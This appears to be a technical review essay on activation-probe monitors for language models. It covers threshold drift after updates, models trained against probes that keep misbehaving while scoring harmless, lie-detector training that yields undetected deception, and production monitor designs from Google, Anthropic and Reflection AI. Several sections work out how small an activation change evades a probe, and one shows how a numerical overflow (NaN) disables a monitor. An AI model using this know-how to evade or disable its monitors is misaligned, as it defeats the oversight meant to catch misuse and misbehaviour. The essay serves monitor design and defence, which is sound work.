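A monitor can also use angles between activations instead of the stored coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed examples. After an update, the new model processes these examples again, so the reference points move with the model. Ordinary probes lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC after LoRA fine-tuning of two Qwen models, and probes based on the angles lost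 less.

### A threshold can fail while the AUROC holds

AUROC depends only on the order of scores, so it can miss a shift that moves them all together. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested probes for harmful prompts on 16 public model updates, keeping the threshold that originally flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions raised false positives from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by less than 0.006. A later update to the instruction-following version moved scores the other way, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

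If the scores were normally distributed and kept the same spread, the first update raised them by about 1.3 sd and the second lowered them by about 1 sd. The second shift, which nobody intended, is a third of the margin in the worked example.

Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts restored the intended false-positive rate in all nine tests. Mapping activations back to the old model, as Duan did, preserved the AUROC but often left the false-positive rate wrong, so a developer has to check both measures after an update.

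### Direction matters more than size

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the same Mistral model on different kinds of data and measured how far the average activation on harmless prompts moved. They expressed each coordinate's move in standard deviations. After 25 steps on general instructions, the average had moved by 28.9 units and the probe's recall had risen by 3.9 points. After 400 steps on safety data, the average had moved by only 25.1 units, but recall had risen by 19 points because the fixed threshold now flagged more prompts of every kind.

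The difference was mainly in direction. The cosine between the shift and the probe's direction was −0.001 after the general training and 0.046 after the safety training. Multiplying each cosine by the length of its shift gives about −0.04 and 1.2 units of movement along the probe's direction. The safety shift was still almost perpendicular to that direction (87°), but it was long, so a small component was enough. Each result comes from a single training run.

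A deliberate change can be much smaller than many harmless accidental ones. In the worked example, the shortest change that brings the score down to the threshold is 3 units long. That is about five times the length of the rounding noise and one-eighteenth the length of the change a typo makes at its own token. So a monitor that tolerates typos could still miss a much smaller change along its probe's direction.

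An evader doesn't need full control of the direction either. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an adversary who can choose the best direction, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The change must then be about √(d/m) times the minimum length. With m = 41 and d = 4,096, that is ten times the minimum, or 30 units in the example, compared with 192 for a random direction.

Testing a probe with random noise also cannot show whether it is vulnerable to sparse changes. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to every coordinate, the scores of the even and concentrated probes both vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, because both weight vectors have length 1. The two probes would therefore perform equally well in a rounding test. But a model that changes only ten coordinates can evade the concentrated probe with far smaller changes than it needs to evade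 the even one.

Unlike accidental changes, training against a monitor can steer activations in a direction that evades it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), such training moved harmful activations across a fixed probe's threshold, although a newly trained probe could still have separated them from harmless ones.

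## Training experiments: models optimised against a probe

Several groups have trained language models against probes, but none of the studies described here counted how many coordinates changed. The mathematics of optimisation gives a first guess, because each training rule favours a certain kind of change, and the experiments provide indirect evidence.

### Which change lowers a score fastest

Suppose first that training could move the activation x directly. Changing coordinate i changes a linear probe's score by wᵢ times as much, so the gradient of the score is w at every x. Each step of plain gradient descent on the score therefore moves x along −w, with each coordinate moving in proportion to its weight. With equal weights, this is the dense change from the earlier margin example, in which all 4,096 coordinates move by 0.047 sd.

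Each coordinate then contributes to the drop in the score in proportion to its squared weight. The ten coordinates with the largest weights in absolute value account for 0.24% of the drop if all the weights are equal, 2.7% if they are normally distributed, and 50% for the concentrated probe.

Other update rules favour different changes. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) analyses steepest descent, a family of methods that take the step that lowers the objective most for its size. The methods differ in how they measure size, and gradient descent uses ordinary length (the ℓ2 norm). If size is the total distance moved across all coordinates (the ℓ1 norm), the best step moves only the coordinate with the largest gradient, which is called coordinate descent. If size is the largest single move (the ℓ∞ norm), the best step moves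 every coordinate equally far, because moving the others as far as the first doesn't increase the step's size.

The table shows the three rules applied to the concentrated probe, in which ten coordinates hold half the squared weight. Each rule lowers the score by 3.

| Measure of size | Coordinates that move | Size of the moves | Share of the drop from the ten heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of moves (ℓ1) | one heavy coordinate | 13.4 sd | 100% |
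| Ordinary length (ℓ2) | all, in proportion to weight | 0.67 sd for the heavy ten, 0.03 sd for the rest | 50% |
| Largest move (ℓ∞) | all, equally | 0.06 sd | 5% |

(The ten heavy weights tie in this example, so the ℓ1 rule also allows any mixture of those ten coordinates. A real probe's weights would hardly ever tie.)

The choice of update rule can affect where training ends up as well as how it gets there. Gunasekar and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers trained with a standard type of loss on classes that a linear boundary can separate. In that setting, steepest descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, measured by the norm that defines its steps, so different norms can lead to different boundaries. For squared error, they found no similarly simple result.

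Developers usually train language models with Adam, which is closer to the last row of the table than to the first. Adam and its predecessor AdaGrad divide each parameter's gradient by a measure of how large its past gradients were. In the toy model the gradient never changes, so the division leaves only its sign, and all coordinates move by the same amount. Only coordinate descent, which isn't usually used to train language models, would favour a sparse change here.

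### From activations to weights

Real training changes weights, and activations change as a consequence. In the simplest case, the monitored activation is x = Wh, where h is the input to one layer and W is its weight matrix. The gradient of the score with respect to W is the matrix whᵀ, the product of the column w and the row hᵀ. After a gradient step of size η, the activation for another input h′ changes by

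−η (h · h′) w.

The change is again along −w, and its length depends on how similar the two inputs are. So training on harmful text will also move the activations of harmless text if the layer's inputs for the two are similar.

The toy model becomes less reliable with more layers. To first order, the change in an activation is −ηKw, where the matrix K depends on how strongly each weight affects each coordinate. If some coordinates are easier to move than others, the change is weighted towards them. The mechanism that Mao and colleagues found for massive activations is an extreme case, in which a moderate change in one number produces very large changes in a few coordinates.

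Multiplying weights together can also change which solutions gradient descent tends to reach. Suppose an effective weight β is the square of a stored weight u. A gradient step on u then changes β at a rate proportional to β, so an effective weight of 1 changes 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 if the loss has the same gradient with respect to each. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) analyses networks of this kind with any number of layers, and relates gradient descent on the stored weights to mirror descent on the effective ones. In mirror descent, each step depends on the current values of the weights, which can concentrate change in a few of them.

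Gunasekar and colleagues describe evidence that gradient descent on two matrix factors U and V often finds a product UVᵀ built from few directions, while gradient descent on the full matrix does not have this tendency. LoRA, the fine-tuning method used in several of the experiments below, limits the number of directions by design, because it represents each correction as a product of two thin matrices.

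Training also has other goals, such as keeping the model useful, which constrain some changes more than others. Sparse changes are therefore possible in a real network, but a penalty on a probe's score is no particular reason to expect them.

### Frozen probes and updated probes

The most direct evidence comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, in which researchers used probes to train models to be less harmful and more honest. For harmfulness, they started with two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons before answering. Probes scored the activations at each token of a model's responses, and training lowered those scores while keeping the model's predictions on ordinary requests close to those of the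 original model.

The experiments tested linear and nonlinear probes, singly and in groups that raised a flag if any member did. The main comparison was between frozen probes and probes refitted to the model's current activations after every update.

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every model and type of probe. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that updated probes reduced harmfulness much further, from 0.70 to 0.16 for Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 for Llama. On 100 prompts that press a model to contradict its own beliefs, Qwen's honesty score also rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes, with no loss of general ability.

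Refitting mattered more than the probe's design. Fitting a new probe from scratch after each update worked about as well as adjusting the old one, and results were similar whether a group had one member or 64.

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers also plotted how activations moved while they trained Llama against a frozen linear probe. In the first five steps, harmful and harmless activations shifted together in the direction opposite the probe's weight vector w, until the harmful ones had crossed the threshold. The two groups remained separable. The one-layer calculation predicts this shift, which changes many dimensions unless w is concentrated on a few coordinates. The researchers did not report whether it was.

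The developer can correct this kind of shift simply by resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts, as Shire and Kim did after ordinary updates.

Fel and colleagues, however, found more than a shift along −w. After 50 updates, they applied the original probe to 1,000 stored answers. Its AUROC, which a pure shift would have left unchanged, had fallen from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. The fall was similar whether training had used a fixed probe or a refitted one. After 400 updates on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.30, so the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, and no change of threshold could have corrected this. The two studies measured different texts at different stages, so both descriptions may be right, with an early shift along −w followed by a change in how the model separates the classes.

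New linear probes trained on the optimised models still worked. Fel and colleagues' refitted probes scored 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates and 0.83 to 0.87 across layers after 400. A nonlinear probe scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, and the gain was similar in models trained without a harm penalty, so there was little sign that harmfulness had moved into a nonlinear form. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, new probes on the selected models came within 0.03 of the original AUROC for harmfulness and within 0.01 for honesty.

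Fel and colleagues penalised scores only at layer 19 during training, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, so a second fixed probe at a nearby layer would have been a poor backup. The activation vectors also grew longer, which a distance-based monitor might have detected, but nobody tested one.

Fel and colleagues ran each harmfulness setting only once. They tested the refitted probes mostly on stored or benchmark texts, and the probes may work less well on misbehaviour that the trained model produces itself. Some of the fall in harmfulness came from broken or evasive text. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

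### Scoring the activation or rewarding the text

Training can use a probe's score in two ways. It can send the gradient back through the probe, which pushes the activations directly along −w. Or it can use the score to compute a fixed reward for each text and make texts with higher rewards more likely. In the second case, w affects which texts the model learns to write, but training doesn't directly push the activations for a given text along −w.

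Fel and colleagues compared training against a probe with and without gradients through it, using a puzzle in which the model had to reach a target number by arithmetic. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and a forbidden file gave the exact number. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to open the file every time. Both methods nearly eliminated this, and the model solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. The original probe's accuracy on stored examples fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing, when training used gradients through the probe, but was still 0.87 to 0.90 when it did not. A refitted probe reached at least 0.97 in both cases.

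A probe can stop working even when the model has stopped misbehaving. A low probe score after training is weak evidence of either honesty or evasion unless someone checks the model's behaviour separately.

In the harmfulness experiments, the best method that avoided gradients through the probe used a fixed copy of the original model to grade the text. It reduced harmfulness to 0.01, but the trained models refused 14 to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2 to 10% for the method with gradients. With longer training, answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals.

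Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found a smaller difference in a 1-billion-parameter model. When gradients passed through the probes, the AUROC of the probes used in training was 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 after the same training without a penalty. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When a probe chose the preferred replies, its AUROC stayed at 0.98. When a text classifier chose them, AUROC fell to 0.87 for probes not used in training and to 0.77 for newly trained ones. These are single training runs, but they suggest that probes can lose some accuracy even when training puts no pressure on them. *The Obfuscation Atlas* likewise reports that activations drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not a deception detector affected the reward.

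### Conditions that favoured honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, examined when such training makes a model honest. They used 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies, and simulated reviewers who preferred a lie unless a detector had flagged it, so there was always an incentive to lie undetected. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often it deceived.

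How often the model lied depended heavily on the detector's recall, the share of lies it caught. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model tries out its own replies, deception was rare when recall was over 90%, but most replies were deceptive when it was below about 70%. In one run with 95% recall, 8% of the replies were lies, and in another with 57% recall, 93% were.

DPO was much safer. Fewer than 25% of replies were deceptive at realistic levels of recall. DPO trains on a fixed set of replies, so it is less likely to steer the model toward lies the detector misses.

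A stronger penalty for departing from the original, honest model also reduced deception, bringing it towards zero when the probe's recall was about 70%. The penalty had less effect at about 90% recall, probably because few undetected lies remained for the model to learn from.

Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a detector with recall above 90%, a training method with little exploration, strong regularisation towards a trusted model, and separate monitors that are not used in training. They used one dataset and simulated reviewers, and they doubt that such strong regularisation is practical for the most capable models. They also ran the detector on the original model's activations, not the trained model's, so their results concern changes in the text and don't measure how many coordinates a model changes when its own activations are monitored.

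Nearly all of the deceptive model's replies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, though it would also have caused more false alarms.

### Few directions, many coordinates

Studies designed to test evasion agree that it is possible. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that evasion lowered performance on writing database queries, a complex task. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that monitors that score single tokens were highly vulnerable, while those that pool over all the tokens remained effective. *Neural Chameleons* reports that evasion shifted activations into a low-dimensional subspace.

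The drop in performance is consistent with the earlier intervention results, in which a probe read parts of the signal that the behaviour depended on and parts that it didn't. The pooling result concerns sparsity over tokens, since a pooled monitor can raise a flag even if the evidence remains at only some tokens.

Of these findings, the low-dimensional subspace comes closest to "a few dimensions", but a move along even one direction in it can change every coordinate. A change within a typical ten-dimensional subspace can leave at most nine coordinates fixed, so it alters at least 4,087 others. A low-dimensional change involves few coordinates only if the subspace lines up with the coordinate axes.

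Sparse changes to individual activations can also span many dimensions when taken together. Suppose 4,096 activation vectors each change in just one coordinate, a different one for each vector. Together, the changes span all 4,096 dimensions. Searching only for a few shared directions would miss this kind of evasion, but checking each coordinate separately could catch it if the changes were large enough.

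### A measurement that would settle the question

The missing measurement is a breakdown of the drop in a probe's score. A researcher would take texts in which the model misbehaves, run the same texts through the model before and after training, and record the activations at the monitored layer. Using the same texts separates changes in the activations from changes in what the model writes. If δ is the change in one activation, coordinate i contributes

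cᵢ = −wᵢδᵢ

to the drop, and all the contributions add up to the total. The share due to the top k coordinates is then

S(k) = (sum of the k largest cᵢ) / (sum of all cᵢ).

This measure needs no threshold for deciding whether a coordinate has changed. The researcher could report S(10), S(100) and the smallest k for which S(k) reaches 90%, once with coordinates chosen separately for each activation and once with the same coordinates for all activations.

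A useful baseline is the share that a move along −w would give, which equals the top coordinates' share of the squared weight. Suppose S(10) is 50%. Gradient descent in the toy model would produce exactly this share with the concentrated probe, so the sparsity would come from the probe. With the even probe, the expected share is 0.24%, so training itself must have favoured a few coordinates.

The same calculation works for sparse-autoencoder features. Feature j's contribution to the drop in probe score is −(w · dⱼ) times the change in its activity, where dⱼ is its decoder vector. The autoencoder reconstructs activations only approximately, so the share of the drop that lies in the reconstruction error should also be reported. This error may grow when the model is trained against the probe if the autoencoder was fitted to the model before that training.

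A linear probe's score depends only on the activation's component along the probe's weight vector w, so measuring along w would always attribute 100% of the drop in score to one direction. The researcher should instead find the main directions of the changes δ across many activations, without using w, and calculate how much of the drop the first k of them explain.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, came close to this measurement, though they trained on preferred replies rather than against a probe. For four language models, they calculated how much each MLP neuron changed the activation along a toxicity probe's direction. They also set the 256 neurons in each original model whose output vectors were most closely aligned with that direction to their activity levels after training. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came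 from small shifts spread across the other neurons.

This is evidence for a distributed change, with two qualifications. First, each neuron normally writes to every coordinate, so the number of neurons involved isn't the number of coordinates changed. Second, Yang and colleagues chose the 256 neurons by their alignment with the probe, so the 256 that contributed most to the drop might explain more of it.

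They also found that only 52 to 58% of neurons lowered the component along the toxicity direction, while the others raised it. Because such effects partly cancel, S(k) can exceed 100%. If some coordinates lower a score by 5 and the rest raise it by 2, the net drop is 3, and the first group accounts for 167% of it. Researchers should therefore also report each share relative to the total reduction from only the coordinates that lower the score.

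Three checks would connect the measurement to evasion. The first is to count only cases that the probe flagged before training but not afterwards, and in which the model still misbehaves. The second is to repeat the measurement on a model trained the same way but without the probe, because training changes activations regardless. The third is to apply only the top k changes to the original activation and let the model continue. If the score falls below the threshold and the behaviour persists, changing k coordinates is enough to evade the probe. This check also works for nonlinear probes, whose scores don't split neatly into one contribution per coordinate.

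## Monitors in production

Companies have deployed probes in live services without waiting for that measurement. Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI have published their designs in some detail. Their main protections are pooling scores over many tokens, reading several layers, and adding a second detector that reads text instead of activations. Each helps against some kinds of evasion, but none limits how much a single activation dimension can contribute to the score.

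### Pooling over tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings shaped the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The probes read one layer, halfway through the model, and turn the activations of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, into one score.

The simplest probe averages a weighted sum over all the tokens:

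f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ.

The others first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a shorter vector yⱼ. An attention probe then computes a weighted average, in which a learned vector q sets how much each token counts and another, v, sets what it contributes. It does this with several pairs of vectors, called heads, and adds up the results:

f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ].

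MultiMax replaces the average with the highest-scoring token for each head:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

The probe they selected for further tests, Max of Rolling Means Attention, takes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, this is

f = maxₜ [ Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) ],

where j runs over the ten tokens ending at t.

Kramár and colleagues trained these probes only on short prompts and tested them on nine sets of new prompts. Four sets were harmless: ordinary short prompts, ordinary long prompts (averaging over 900,000 tokens), and short and multi-turn conversations about legitimate security work. The other five contained short attacks, long attacks, multi-turn attacks, known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards) and attacks written by an automated red team. The table compares four probes with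 Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the text directly.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Max of Rolling Means Attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

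The mean fails on long prompts because a short harmful passage hardly moves an average over 900,000 tokens. Mahalanobis distance has the same dilution problem with a change to one coordinate. Taking the maximum solves this but causes false alarms on long harmless prompts, which have many chances to produce one high score. The rolling version removes most of these by requiring ten neighbouring tokens to score highly on average. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks and flagging 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training took 22 times as much compute.

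The overall error is a weighted average over the nine sets. Kramár and colleagues say they give missed attacks a weight of 5, false alarms on ordinary traffic 50 and false alarms on security work 2, but their published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2% and Flash's about 3.1%, which would put the probe further behind Flash than in the published totals.

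### Few tokens or few coordinates

Pooling can limit the influence of a single token. Suppose a linear probe gives a prompt's five tokens scores of 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, and the monitor flags any pooled score above 0. Rolling pooling here averages the scores of two consecutive tokens with equal weights.

| Pooling rule | Original score | Last token falls to −20 | One coordinate lowers every token by 5 |
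|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Highest rolling mean | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | −1 |

One extreme token can lower the mean below the threshold. The other rules still detect the two high-scoring tokens, because the extreme token affects only the windows that contain it. An attention probe without windows can do even worse than the mean, because a token with a large q·y gets nearly all of the attention weight.

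Every rule fails when one coordinate shifts by the same amount at every token, as the last column shows. A change to the model's weights can cause such a shift, though a typo rarely does. Pooled monitors did better than single-token monitors in evasion tests, perhaps because evading them required changing more tokens rather than more coordinates at each token.

### Reading every layer

Anthropic's researchers began with probes as a cheap filter. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The later system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe reads every layer at each token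 t:

zₜ = Σₗ wₗ·xₜ,ₗ + b,

where l runs over the layers. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates, that is 188,416 weights.

During training, the probe averages zₜ over the last 16 tokens so that one odd token can't get a whole conversation flagged. The training loss gives most weight to the tokens with the highest smoothed scores. Harmful conversations often start harmlessly, and this weighting lets the probe score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

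The live system replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which needs to store only one number. This change makes an extreme token slightly more dangerous because its influence no longer ends after 16 tokens. If the exponential average gave each new token a weight of 1/16, a token that scored −1,000 would still lower the average by about 1 point 64 tokens later.

A probe that read all the layers was clearly better at detecting jailbreaks than probes that read fewer. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts succeeded against the all-layer probe.

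Whether an all-layer probe also protects against sparse changes depends on where the change occurs. If a coordinate shifts only at the last layer, the probe still reads the original values at the other layers. But the residual stream carries an early shift forward, so the same coordinate tends to shift at every later layer, and the probe adds up all these effects. In the extreme case where every layer held the same values, the all-layer probe would be equivalent to a one-layer probe whose weights are the sums of wₗ over the layers, and one coordinate would have just as much influence as it does in a one-layer probe.

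If each layer had its own probe and threshold, a large change at one layer could stop only that layer's probe from triggering. When the layers' scores are summed instead, the same change can outweigh the evidence from all the other layers. Separate probes may still fail together, as they did in Fel and colleagues' experiments.

### A second detector that reads text

The second stage of Anthropic's system is a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that researchers trained to classify the text of a conversation. If a model changed its activations but wrote the same text, this classifier's score would stay the same, whether the model changed one coordinate or all of them. Of the three protections, this one is therefore the most relevant to a model that hides its activations.

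The probe also makes different mistakes from the text classifier. On the recorded attacks, its scores were less correlated with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's let fewer attacks through than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting on the same data they used for testing, but equal weights did nearly as well, so reusing the data probably made little difference.

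The text classifier reads only the conversations that the probe sends to it. For those, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score.

A month-long test on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic didn't affect the replies users received. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system needed about one-fortieth as much computation as a text classifier that reads everything.

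Google's cascade works similarly. The probe clears prompts that score at or below a lower threshold, flags those at or above an upper one, and leaves the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars overlap widely. The probe and Flash have different weaknesses here as well. The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42.5% of the automated red team's attacks, while Flash missed 8.7% and 20.7%.

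In both cascades, if a model lowers its probe score far enough, the conversation never reaches the second detector. The score has to fall farther than it would to avoid a flag, though, because the threshold for sending a case on is lower than the threshold for flagging it.

If probe scores on ordinary traffic are normally distributed, a probe that sends on 5.5% of cases has a threshold 1.6 sd above the average, compared with 3.3 sd for a probe that works alone and flags 0.05%. The flagged activation in the worked example scores 5.3 sd above the average, so its score would have to drop by 3.7 sd instead of 2.0 to evade the probe. With the concentrated probe, that means moving ten coordinates by 1.7 sd each instead of 0.9. With even weights and a change to every coordinate, each one still moves only 0.06 sd.

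A designer could close much of the gap by also sending the text classifier a random sample of the conversations that the probe clears. If 300 conversations had evaded the probe, a 1% sample would give the classifier a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. Sampling takes far less compute than classifying every conversation, but it detects repeated misbehaviour and usually misses any single instance.

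### What limits the weight on one coordinate

The closest these designs come to a limit is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Google and Reflection AI both use it. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. Splitting the weight evenly gives a sum of squares of 0.5, compared with 1 if it all goes on one coordinate, so weight decay favours the even split. It gives no such protection if one coordinate carries information that the others lack. None of the published designs discards the largest terms of the sum or takes a vote over groups of coordinates.

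Reflection AI's probe limits the values of the coordinates instead of their weights. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes this probe for Beam, the company's language model. The probe takes the 5,120 coordinates that enter one layer, rescales them by the vector's overall size and compresses them to 64 features per token. A small recurrent network then updates a running state as the conversation continues, so each score reflects the current token and earlier ones. The threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. In new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 10.8% of harmless ones, many of them in conversations that had harmful passages elsewhere.

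The rescaling makes it easier to evade the even probe in the worked example by changing a single coordinate. It limits each coordinate to √d before any learned adjustment, or 64 when d is 4,096, so one coordinate can contribute at most 64/64 = 1 to the score. But a very large coordinate also makes the vector longer, and the rescaling then shrinks all the others. Moving a single coordinate by about 88 sd would take the flagged activation below the threshold, compared with 192 sd for the same probe without rescaling.

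Such an evasion would probably be useless to the model, because its own layers apply the same kind of rescaling and would lose the same information. Rescaling also prevents a model from changing the probe's score by shrinking the whole activation vector.

Some production probes read sparse-autoencoder features instead of activation coordinates. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built such probes for the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information. They worked better than other approaches when Goodfire trained them on synthetic data and applied them to real data. This is a good practical reason to use features, despite the risk that a probe puts most of its weight on a few of them.

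### When one invalid number disables a monitor

Numerical overflow can give a single coordinate more influence over a probe's score than its weight would. A value too large for its number format, like those in Gemma-3-4B, becomes infinite. If a probe then divides that coordinate by the vector's length, which is also infinite, the result is NaN ("not a number"), and so is every score computed from it. In standard computer arithmetic, NaN never counts as above a threshold, so a monitor that relies on this test alone would not flag the input.

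The solution is to treat an invalid score as an alarm, or at least to send the case to another detector. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software for running probes inside live systems that gives operators a similar choice. If a probe takes too long to respond, they can let the model continue (failing open) or block it (failing closed). No published account reports that an overflow has disabled a production probe. But Cunningham and colleagues found during development and testing that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through even when the classifier worked, so it is worth testing whether an overflow could disable a probe.

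### Users who write prompts and models that change

Anthropic had people try to get around its production system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. That is 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for an earlier cascade without a probe. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.03, so the test doesn't show that the new system is more robust than the earlier one. Serious vulnerabilities were still rare, and the new system used much less computation.

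Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to a defence, and they cite work arguing that it may be impossible to do so. Reflection AI's test didn't include attacks adapted to the probe. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks that an automated red team had recorded against Beam without the probe. If attacks that the probe flagged by the end of the response are counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of 88 harmful behaviours, the probe failed to flag at least one successful attack.

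In all these tests, the adversary was a user, or a program acting as a user, and could change only the prompt. The model's weights stayed the same, and the model received no reward for a low score. Hours of red-teaming therefore give almost no evidence about whether training could produce a sparse change, or even a dense one along the probe's direction.

Later deployments in 2026 also mostly addressed misuse. Anthropic introduced six probes for cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Cyber Security News, and Fortune (2026) reported that they flag potential misuse in real time. Anthropic describes the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June, as separate AI systems but does not say whether they read the main model's activations. If they detect a request in a restricted area, an older model answers instead, which happened in under 5% of sessions. An external bug bounty found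 no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Other monitors watch for misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn a reward, and that probes detect it.

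These monitors are closer to the case in question, because training could reward a model for evading them. Reflection AI is interested in using probe scores as a training signal, and Alfano and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the probe is robust to a model that tries to evade it, particularly under such training. Training on a fixed probe's scores would recreate the conditions in which models learned to score as harmless while remaining harmful.
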